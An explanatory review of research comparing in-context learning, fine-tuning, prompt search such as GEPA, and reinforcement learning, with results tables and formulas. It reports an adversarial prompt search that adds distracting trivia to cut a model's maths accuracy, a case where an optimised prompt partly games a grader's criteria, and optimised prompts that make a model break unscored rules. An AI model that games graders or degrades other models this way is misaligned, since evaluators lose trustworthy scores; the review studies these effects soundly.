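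Next-token training helps to explain the failure. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but does not train the model to produce A after B. When the sentence is in the context, the model can attend to both parts and infer either from the other.

Learning in context also did better on the syllogisms, and moderately better overall on the larger body of knowledge. For the largest datasets, the context held only an eighth of the documents, because longer contexts made the model perform worse, so the advantage didn't come from having more text.

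Learning in context had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning for comparisons between nonsense creatures, and giving the celebrities nonsense names made it much less accurate. Fine-tuning alone led to some correct reversals when other facts supported them. For instance, the fact that eagles have wings also connects eagles with birds. When the documents gave only one fact about a category, neither method did well. A smaller Gemini model did worse in context than after fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms.

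### Adding inferences to the training data

Lampinen and colleagues addressed this by having a model draw the inferences in context and then training on them. In one prompt, they asked the model to rephrase and reverse each sentence. In another, they gave it the whole training set and asked what followed from combining a particular document with the rest. Fine-tuning on the original documents plus these inferences matched learning in context on the celebrity data and often beat it elsewhere. The added text only made explicit what the original documents already implied.

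The benefit doesn't extend to facts that haven't had this treatment. In a follow-up, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught Gemini 2.5 Flash two invented bodies of knowledge and added inferences for only one. On the other, the model did no better than after plain fine-tuning. Chaudhry et al. also suspect that the improvement on pure reversals came mostly from added sentences that duplicated the test questions.

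Using reinforcement learning to teach the model to recall relevant facts before answering worked better. It helped with both bodies of knowledge, including the one not used in the reinforcement learning. In one example, the question described a record-breaking free-diver who swam with the Kraken. The model listed celebrities one at a time, recalling that one was an architect and another a hoverboard racer, until a description matched. Each check was easy because fine-tuning had taught the model to go from name to description. Writing the facts down also brought them from the weights into the context, where the model could compare them with the question.

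The method depends on the model generating the right name and checking it correctly, and it still performed much worse than learning in context on pure reversals. *Latent learning* (2025) argues for a related solution, which is to complement the model's weights with a memory of past experiences that it can retrieve.

### Learning a grammar

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, using invented languages made of meaningless strings. Each language had a grammar that determined which strings of symbols, such as the digits 1 to 9, were valid. The researchers gave 18 base models of up to 13 billion parameters between 1 and 1,024 valid strings, either by fine-tuning or in the prompt, where the context window limited the number. They checked whether a model gave new valid strings a higher probability than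 strings made invalid by one edit. On their scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99 with enough examples, such as 512. Learning in context did worse than fine-tuning in most models but came close in a few, such as Mistral-7B. With up to 32 examples in context, the average for a model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. The two methods did about equally well when some of the grammar's rules were changed before testing, and both worked only for the smallest change.

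| | Lampinen and colleagues | Ghosh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information to learn | Separate facts | Rules behind many examples |
| Test beyond the training data | Conclusions that follow from the facts | Strings from a changed grammar |
| Models | Gemini 1.5 Flash, trained as an assistant | Base models of up to 13 billion parameters |
| Better method on that test | Usually context | Neither |

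The tests that go beyond the training data differ most. A reversal follows logically from a fact the model has seen, so a method can do well by letting the model use that fact more flexibly. A changed grammar rule doesn't follow from anything in the examples, so the model couldn't have inferred it with either method, and a tie is unsurprising.

Fine-tuning probably did better on the original grammar because a model needs many examples to infer a grammar's rules. Fine-tuning could go over the strings up to 50 times, while repeating them in the context made results worse. A single fact requires much less exposure, and Gemini had already learned how words like "more" and "less" work.

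Both studies found that unfamiliar words or symbols weaken learning in context, and that some smaller models are bad at it. Lampinen and colleagues also tested a made-up procedure resembling calculus. Learning in context did better than fine-tuning when there were few examples, but its results hardly changed as the number grew, while fine-tuning improved steadily. A company would therefore probably do better to put a new refund policy in the context, and to consider fine-tuning when it has thousands of examples of a fixed format.

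The tie between prompting and fine-tuning on unfamiliar cases may not hold for ordinary language. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning generalized better to different data. They suspect that some models had already seen parts of such public datasets.

### How many examples a prompt is worth

In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) tried to express the value of a prompt as a number of labelled examples. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model with 355 million parameters, in two ways. In the first, they added a generic classifier to the model. In the second, they put each question into a written prompt with a blank, such as "Based on the previous passage, can u marry a dead person in france?", and trained the model to fill in "yes" or "no".

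If n_C(a) and n_P(a) are the numbers of examples that the classifier and the prompted version need to reach accuracy a, the prompt's value is the average of

n_C(a) − n_P(a)

over the range of accuracies that both reach. If the classifier needs 1,000 examples to reach 70% and the prompted version needs 300, the prompt is worth 700 examples at that accuracy.

The prompt was worth about 3,500 examples on MNLI, 750 on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ and 280 on RTE, a smaller dataset similar to MNLI. On WiC, a test of word meanings, the model needed about 420 more examples with the prompt than without it. Replacing answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names hardly reduced the benefit on MNLI, which suggests that the layout of the question mattered more there than the meaning of the answers.

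Both versions were fine-tuned, so these figures measure how much a prompt helps training. They don't show how many examples it would take to match a prompt used alone.

### Making an assistant without training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, asked whether a prompt could replace post-training. They had assistants answer 1,000 requests and compared each token with the base model's ranking of possible next tokens after the same text. For Llama 2, the assistant's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed most were often stylistic or cautious, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".

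These figures understate the importance of post-training, because the base model always continued from text the assistant had already written. The biggest differences came near the start of an answer, where a single token such as "sorry" can determine whether the rest is a refusal.

The team then wrote a prompt called URIAL, with general instructions and three example answers in the style of a polite, well-organised assistant. With this prompt, the Mistral-7B base model averaged 4.63 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.44 for the official assistant version. The result supported Zhou and colleagues' idea that post-training mainly teaches style.

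Later tests were less favourable. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used MT-Bench, which gives scores out of ten for a model's first answer and its answer to a follow-up question.

| Model | Base model with URIAL | Assistant version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.40 | 8.74 |
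| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

The prompt nearly matched post-training for Mistral-7B and Llama 2 but fell far behind for Llama 3 and GPT-4, whose developers may have done more or better post-training. Some of URIAL's apparent success also came from the settings for choosing tokens. With the same settings and no examples, a Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

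More examples helped a little, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30. The examples also had to be correct. Pairing six example questions with each other's answers cut Llama 3.1 8B's score from 7.81 to 2.13, although Min and colleagues had found that random labels did little harm in classification.

The official assistants were trained on far more than three examples, so Zhao and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples, using from 3 examples up to 4,000. With high-quality examples, the two methods scored almost the same on first answers. Fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-up questions, where the prompted models did worse than the base model without examples. This seems to be partly because the examples showed only single exchanges. Adding a second exchange to each of URIAL's three examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, but Mistral's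 only from 5.55 to 5.68.

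## Prompt search against reinforcement learning

People wrote most of the prompts in the comparisons so far, and better prompts might have changed the results. A program can search for better prompts by trying different ones on sample tasks and keeping those that score well. Reinforcement learning also uses scored attempts at tasks, known as rollouts, but it changes the model's weights instead of the prompt. Researchers can therefore compare both methods on the same tasks, measuring how much each one improves the model's performance and how many rollouts it needs.

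### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced a search method of that name (short for Genetic-Pareto) and compared it with reinforcement learning. GEPA starts with a simple prompt and repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on three training examples.
2. A language model reads the prompt, the attempts, their scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. It looks for the causes of the failures and rewrites the prompt.
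3. The program runs the new prompt on the same three examples and discards it if the score hasn't improved.
4. If the score has improved, the program tests the new prompt on a separate validation set, records its score on each example and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

In step 1, GEPA considers every prompt that is best, or joint best, on at least one validation example, except those that another prompt matches on every example and beats on at least one. It then picks one of these at random, favouring prompts that are best on many examples. If prompt A solves the first two of three examples and prompt B solves only the third, GEPA picks A two thirds of the time and B one third. A search that always refined A might miss whatever lets B solve the third example. On four tasks, GEPA's rule raised scores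 by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always refining the prompt with the best average.

GEPA produces prompts that are much longer than the ones it starts with. For one task, the system searches Wikipedia, summarises what it finds and then writes a second search query. The starting prompt for that second query was a single sentence. GEPA's version included instructions to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region. An expert might write similar instructions after watching the system fail a few times.

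### The same tasks with GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Ali and colleagues also tested, using groups of 12 attempts at the same task. For an attempt with reward r, GRPO calculates

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and training makes attempts with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. If all 12 attempts fail, they all have the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all 12 attempts in about 89% of groups. GEPA can still use such failures, because the model that rewrites the prompt reads what happened.

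Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The table shows the percentage scores on test questions.

| Task | Original model | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia articles) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 |
| HoVer (finding the articles needed to check a claim) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 |
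| PUPA (using an outside model without revealing private details) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task, while GEPA's budget averaged about 3,900. The paper's headline figure of 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678. GRPO left the model slightly worse at IFBench, so the ratio doesn't measure how quickly the two methods reach the same result.

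HotpotQA and HoVer account for more than 90% of GEPA's lead. On the other four tasks, it averaged less than a point above GRPO. The written feedback for HotpotQA and HoVer listed the documents that the system still had to find, and only GEPA could use it, because GRPO learns from a numerical score. Agrawal and colleagues argue that a model can learn more from text than from a score, so GEPA has an advantage wherever such feedback exists. But the experiment compares prompt search with written feedback to training without it, and prompt search might have done much worse without the feedback.

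Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, so GRPO's fixed budget of 24,000 may also have been too small. They trained with LoRA instead of adjusting all the original weights, although full fine-tuning on a simpler version of HoVer gave a similar gap. GRPO's win on AIME-2025 is uncertain too, because the six-point difference comes from nine answers out of 150 (30 problems, each tried five times).

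The mathematics scores may also depend on the set-up. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) measured Qwen3 8B at 47.33 on AIME-2025 with an unoptimised prompt, well above the 38.00 that Agrawal and colleagues got after GRPO training. Their 16,384-token context limit may have cut off some of the model's reasoning. If so, part of the improvement from either method could have come from the model finishing within it.

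Prompt search has practical advantages that these scores don't measure. It works on models whose weights are private. GEPA raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.03 to 65.22, and running it on all six tasks cost $86. A prompt written for one model can also help another. The prompts GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.03, whereas weights trained for one of these models would be useless in the other.

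### How much comes from reading the failures

Chen tested a much simpler search. It shows a language model a few randomly chosen examples of a task, asks it for a prompt, scores that prompt on a validation set and repeats, keeping the best one. Each prompt is written from scratch, without examining where earlier ones failed. On GPT-4.1 Mini, this search matched GEPA's average over the same six tasks with 55% fewer rollouts and about two thirds of the cost.

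The averages matched because differences on individual tasks cancelled out. GEPA did better on HotpotQA, by six points, and on LiveBench-Math, while the simple search did better on IFBench, PUPA and HoVer. The HoVer result is less convincing because Chen first tried a small budget, got a weak result and reported a longer run of 7,068 rollouts instead. The comparison also used only one run on this model. Still, it suggests that trying many prompts and measuring them accounts for much of GEPA's benefit, and that reading the failures matters most on tasks with several steps of reasoning.

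### Searching for a harmful prompt

Prompt search can also be used to find text that makes a model perform worse. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score and had GEPA add distracting text to a prompt for GPT-5 Mini. The prompt still had to describe the task correctly. The search used AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, and the final prompt mixed the usual instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. This prompt cut the model's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%.

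Most of the responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. GPT-5 Mini may have solved many of the problems without reporting the answers, so the result is weak evidence of its mathematical ability. It does show that tests with ordinary paraphrases can miss large drops in accuracy. Such paraphrases usually change a recent model's average by only a few points, but a deliberate search found a prompt that lowered accuracy by 66 points, even though a person reading it would have understood the task.

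### Alternating prompt search with training

In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) gave reinforcement learning far more rollouts, and it beat prompt search on two tasks where they measured both. Lakshya Agrawal, the first author of *GEPA*, is also a joint first author of this paper. The table shows the percentage of answers Qwen3 8B got right on CodeIO, which asks for the output of a piece of code, and on a harder version of HoVer.

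| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights and prompt | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| GEPA alone | 30.2 | 10.1 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| GEPA once, then reinforcement learning | 41.5 | 19.3 |
| GEPA and reinforcement learning in alternation | 43.7 | 22.9 |

The size of the training run probably explains much of the conflict with the earlier HoVer result. Each training step used 256 rollouts. The HoVer-hard runs lasted 300 steps, or about 77,000 rollouts, while the CodeIO scores come from step 1,100, after about 280,000. The task and the reinforcement learning method had also changed, but prompt search seems to improve results quickly and then level off, while training keeps improving the model for much longer.

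In the alternating method, GEPA runs every six training steps, using the model's current weights. It supplies up to eight prompts that do well on different problems. The model then attempts each problem eight times, with the attempts divided equally among the prompts, and training compares all eight rewards. The weights therefore adapt to the current prompts before GEPA searches for prompts that suit the new weights.

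To estimate where each method would level off, Tiwari and colleagues fitted a curve to its accuracy R during training:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting accuracy, C is the amount of training, C_mid is the amount at which half the improvement has happened, and B is the steepness of the curve. As C grows, R approaches the ceiling A. The fitted ceiling was higher for alternation than for training alone, at 47.4% against 43.0% on CodeIO, 49.2% against 46.4% on a set of mathematics problems, and 25.0% against 17.3% on HoVer-hard.

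The HoVer-hard estimate probably exaggerates the advantage. Reinforcement learning alone scored 19.7% at its best checkpoint, above its fitted ceiling, and the measured gap was 3.2 points rather than the estimated 7.7. The best score from many checkpoints is partly luck, but this applies to both methods. The alternating method, unlike reinforcement learning alone, also used GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, to rewrite the prompts, and some of GPT-5.2's knowledge could have reached the small model through them.

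Running GEPA once before training gave no lasting benefit, even with as much prompt-search budget as alternation used on HoVer-hard. This is probably because the model eventually learns from training whatever the first prompt supplied. Running GEPA after training was more useful. In a separate test on 221 HoVer-hard problems, it raised the trained model's score from 16.4% to 19.3%, while alternation reached 21.2%.

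That test also shows how closely the weights and prompts had adapted to each other:

| Weights | Prompt | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| From alternation | From alternation | 21.2% |
| From alternation | GEPA's prompt for the original model | 17.9% |
| From alternation | Original | 11.6% |
| Original | From alternation | 10.6% |
| From reinforcement learning alone | Original | 16.4% |

The weights from alternation dropped 3.3 points when paired with a prompt that GEPA had tuned for the original model. With the original prompt, they did worse than weights from ordinary reinforcement learning. A company that trains a model this way could therefore lose much of the gain by rewriting the prompt, so it would have to keep the prompt and the weights together.

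The gains also overlapped. The original model answered about 2.5% of HoVer-hard problems correctly, so the new prompt alone added roughly 1.5 to the log-odds and the new weights alone about 1.6. If the two effects had added up, the combination would have reached about 38%, but it reached only 21.2%. Presumably the new prompt and the new weights improved some of the same things. On the mathematics problems, nearly all the improvement came from the weights. The model used for these had been fine-tuned only briefly and was worse at following instructions, so a new prompt could change its behaviour less.

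Alternating GEPA with training matched the best result of training alone in a third of the steps on CodeIO and HoVer-hard, and in about 70% of the steps on mathematics. Including GEPA's own rollouts, it used 51% fewer rollouts on the first two tasks and 16% fewer on mathematics. Each step on CodeIO took twice as long, though, so the total time there fell by only about a third.

The larger benefit may be for later training. At the same accuracy, alternation had moved the model's output probabilities up to 70% less from the original model's than ordinary training had, as measured by KL divergence. Tiwari and colleagues then trained models on a second task. A model that had first learned mathematics by reinforcement learning alone fell to nearly 0% on HoVer-hard and stayed there for the rest of the 400 steps. One that had learned mathematics by alternation did almost as well as a fresh model.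 When the first task was physics, the difference was smaller, at 24.2% against 19.9%. Putting task-specific advice in the prompt seems to leave the weights more adaptable.

### When the search finds nothing

Prompt search is less dependable than its published gains suggest. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six search methods on four tasks, three times each, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku. In 49% of the 72 runs, the optimised prompt did worse than a plain prompt without examples. The failure rate was higher for Amazon's Nova Lite.

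The odds in the "coin flip" vary by task. On one of the four tasks, all six methods beat the plain prompt, by up to 6.8 points. If they did so in every repeat, about 65% of the runs on the other three tasks made the model worse. The task therefore seems to have mattered more than the search method.

*Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) tested stronger reasoning models. With Qwen3.8-flash, none of four kinds of search gave a statistically significant improvement. On a financial analysis task, GEPA changed the score by 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than the variation from running the same prompt twice. Another method, which begins by rewriting the prompt according to rules about the model's strengths and weaknesses, lowered the score from about 0.67 to between 0.13 and 0.14 in three of five repeats. A developer who deployed one of those three prompts without testing it against the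 original would have made the product much worse.

Yang and Li describe three reasons why a model might fall short on a task:

- **It lacks knowledge.** On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, GEPA went through 28 rounds of rewriting without finding a prompt worth keeping.
- **It runs out of space.** With a limit of 150 output tokens, every method scored close to the minimum.
- **It misunderstands what the task requires,** such as the format of the answer. They think prompt search can fix only this kind of failure.

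The division is useful, but the evidence for it is limited. Most of the tests used only 20 held-out items, so they could easily have missed a modest gain. Some couldn't have shown any gain, since the model already solved all 60 AIME problems. The division also has exceptions, because a prompt can supply some missing knowledge if the training examples contain it. GEPA, for example, prompts the rewriting model to record facts about the task that the assistant may not have later.

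GPT-6 was an exception. On the same financial task, GEPA raised its score from 0.70 to 0.84. GEPA had inferred the grader's criteria from feedback on failed attempts, and the new prompt included a section of style rules that closely matched them. Removing that section lowered the score by 0.035, a quarter of the gain. Yang and Li count this quarter as gaming the grader and the rest as real improvement. Whether matching the criteria counts as gaming depends on the grader, because a summary in the required format is a real improvement if users wanted that format.

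A gain on the validation set may also be partly luck, because the search picks the prompt that happened to do best there. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, found that optimised prompts improved average accuracy by 7.9 points on validation questions but 5.2 points on new ones. On AIME, a 6.2-point gain in validation became a 3.3-point loss on new questions. They also found that in a legal test with 49 questions, one new prompt corrected seven answers but made six correct answers wrong, for a net gain of one. A new prompt for PUPA corrected ten answers without making any wrong. This difference matters to developers whose users rely on the existing answers.

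### Requirements that nobody scored

Prompts often contain rules that the search doesn't score, such as citing sources. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether optimisation makes models break these rules. They registered their hypotheses and measures in advance, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 and the search methods GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad. MIPROv2 uses statistics to decide which combinations of instructions to try, and TextGrad revises prompts according to a model's written criticism.

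Their clearest results came from HotpotQA. The starting prompt told the model to reply with only a single JSON object (a structured format that software can read), to cite only articles it had been given, to answer in at most 20 words, and to say so when the articles didn't contain the answer. The search methods received only the accuracy of the answers. Responses could be no longer than 200 tokens.

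All three methods did harm by the measures Han and Kim had registered. Accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points, but citation failures rose by 11 to 42 points, and the model broke the length rule more often. It looked as if the optimised prompts had led the model to neglect everything except accuracy.

Han and Kim then noticed that the violations of different rules rose and fell together. The new prompts had led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object, and many responses reached 200 tokens before the object appeared. The registered scoring rule counted a response without a readable object as breaking every rule about its content. Such responses made up 98% of the new citation failures. Han and Kim therefore ran the same prompts again with a limit of 1,024 tokens:

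| Measure on HotpotQA | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, 200 tokens | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| No readable answer, 200 tokens | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| Change in citation failures, 200 tokens | – | +22.3 points | +41.6 points | +10.7 points |
| Correct answers, 1,024 tokens | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| No readable answer, 1,024 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
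| Change in citation failures, 1,024 tokens | – | −3.6 points | −3.3 points | −2.2 points |

With more room, the extra citation failures disappeared and accuracy rose further. MIPROv2 went from the least accurate of the three methods to the most accurate. The searches had apparently produced prompts that improved accuracy by getting the model to reason before answering, even though the prompts still told it to output only JSON. The key phrases of the unscored rules remained in 61 of 63 cases, so searching the new prompt for them would not have revealed the problem.

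The one real violation that remained with the larger limit was an introduction before the JSON object, which the model wrote in 26% to 62% of responses, depending on the method. Software that accepts only pure JSON would reject these responses. It would also reject most responses to the starting prompt, because the model usually put formatting marks around the object, though these are easy to strip out.

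Adding the rules to the score helped only partly. When any violation scored zero, GEPA's share of strictly valid responses rose from 19% to 74% under the 200-token limit, but its accuracy fell from 53.6% to 47.4%. MIPROv2 found no usable prompt and returned the original. The starting prompt broke the format rule more than 90% of the time, so nearly every attempt scored zero and the search had little information for comparing prompts. Han and Kim tested only one model, and they limited each search to 500 rollouts, so a longer search might find prompts that produce both accurate and valid responses.

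### When prompt search has room to help

A search can succeed only if some prompts are clearly better than others and the scores reveal which ones. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, put this into a formula. Suppose a search tries N prompts on one question, with M attempts for each, and prompt n has a true success rate of pₙ. The expected variance of the measured scores is

((N − 1)/N²) Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

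where p̄ is the average success rate. The first term is noise, because the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The second is the real difference between prompts.

For example, 16 prompts might each succeed about half the time, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between their true success rates. With 30 attempts each, the noise term is about 0.0078 and the real differences contribute 0.0009, so the best score mostly reflects luck. The two terms would be equal at about 260 attempts per prompt. If the standard deviation were 15 points, the real differences would contribute 0.0225, and 30 attempts would be plenty.

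Gao and colleagues measured both the differences between prompts and the noise for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On instruction-following tasks, results varied a great deal between prompts, and GEPA raised the IFBench score from 35.0% to 39.1%. On AIME, the noise was larger than the differences between prompts, and GEPA left the score almost unchanged, at 46.9% compared with 47.0%. This fits Yang and Li's view that search helps when a model misunderstands what a task requires, because it is much easier to explain a format in a prompt than to supply a proof.

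More training questions reduce the noise in comparisons between prompts, but they can also hide real differences, because a prompt that helps with one mathematics problem may hurt on another. Gao and colleagues therefore selected the two AIME problems from 2024 whose success rates differed most between prompts. They used reinforcement learning to train a model that writes system prompts, while the model that answered the questions stayed fixed. The answering model scored 54.0% on AIME-2025 with prompts from a writer trained on only those two problems, compared with 47.2% when the writer was trained on all 30. The prompts from the two-problem training also improved the performance of a larger Qwen3 model.

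The winning prompt contained instructions to think aloud without self-editing and to include doubts and dead ends. GEPA's prompt contained detailed advice about a kind of geometry problem from the training set, which was unlikely to come up again. But basing a prompt on only two questions is unreliable. Another pair gave 50.1%, one question used alone lowered the score to 45.0%, and the method improved a 1.7-billion-parameter model by just over one point. On IFBench, where good prompts tend to help with most questions, using fewer questions made the results worse.

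It is harder to predict which edits will help. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) compared successive versions of prompts from real searches and tested 60 combinations of an edit type and a task type. Only two had a statistically reliable link with accuracy after correction for the number of tests. On tasks that require a sequence of steps, prompts that encouraged the model to monitor its own reasoning gained about six points in accuracy, and prompts with more irrelevant or redundant material lost about six. Searches often make several edits at once, so these two results may not reflect the effect of a single edit.

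Gao and colleagues' formula suggests a cheap test to run before a full search. A developer can write a dozen quite different prompts, run each many times on the same questions, and check whether their scores differ by more than chance would explain. If they don't, a search will probably pick a prompt that scored well by luck, and the money may be better spent on training or on retrieving missing information. Otherwise, the developer can run the search, setting aside some questions to compare the final prompt with the original.
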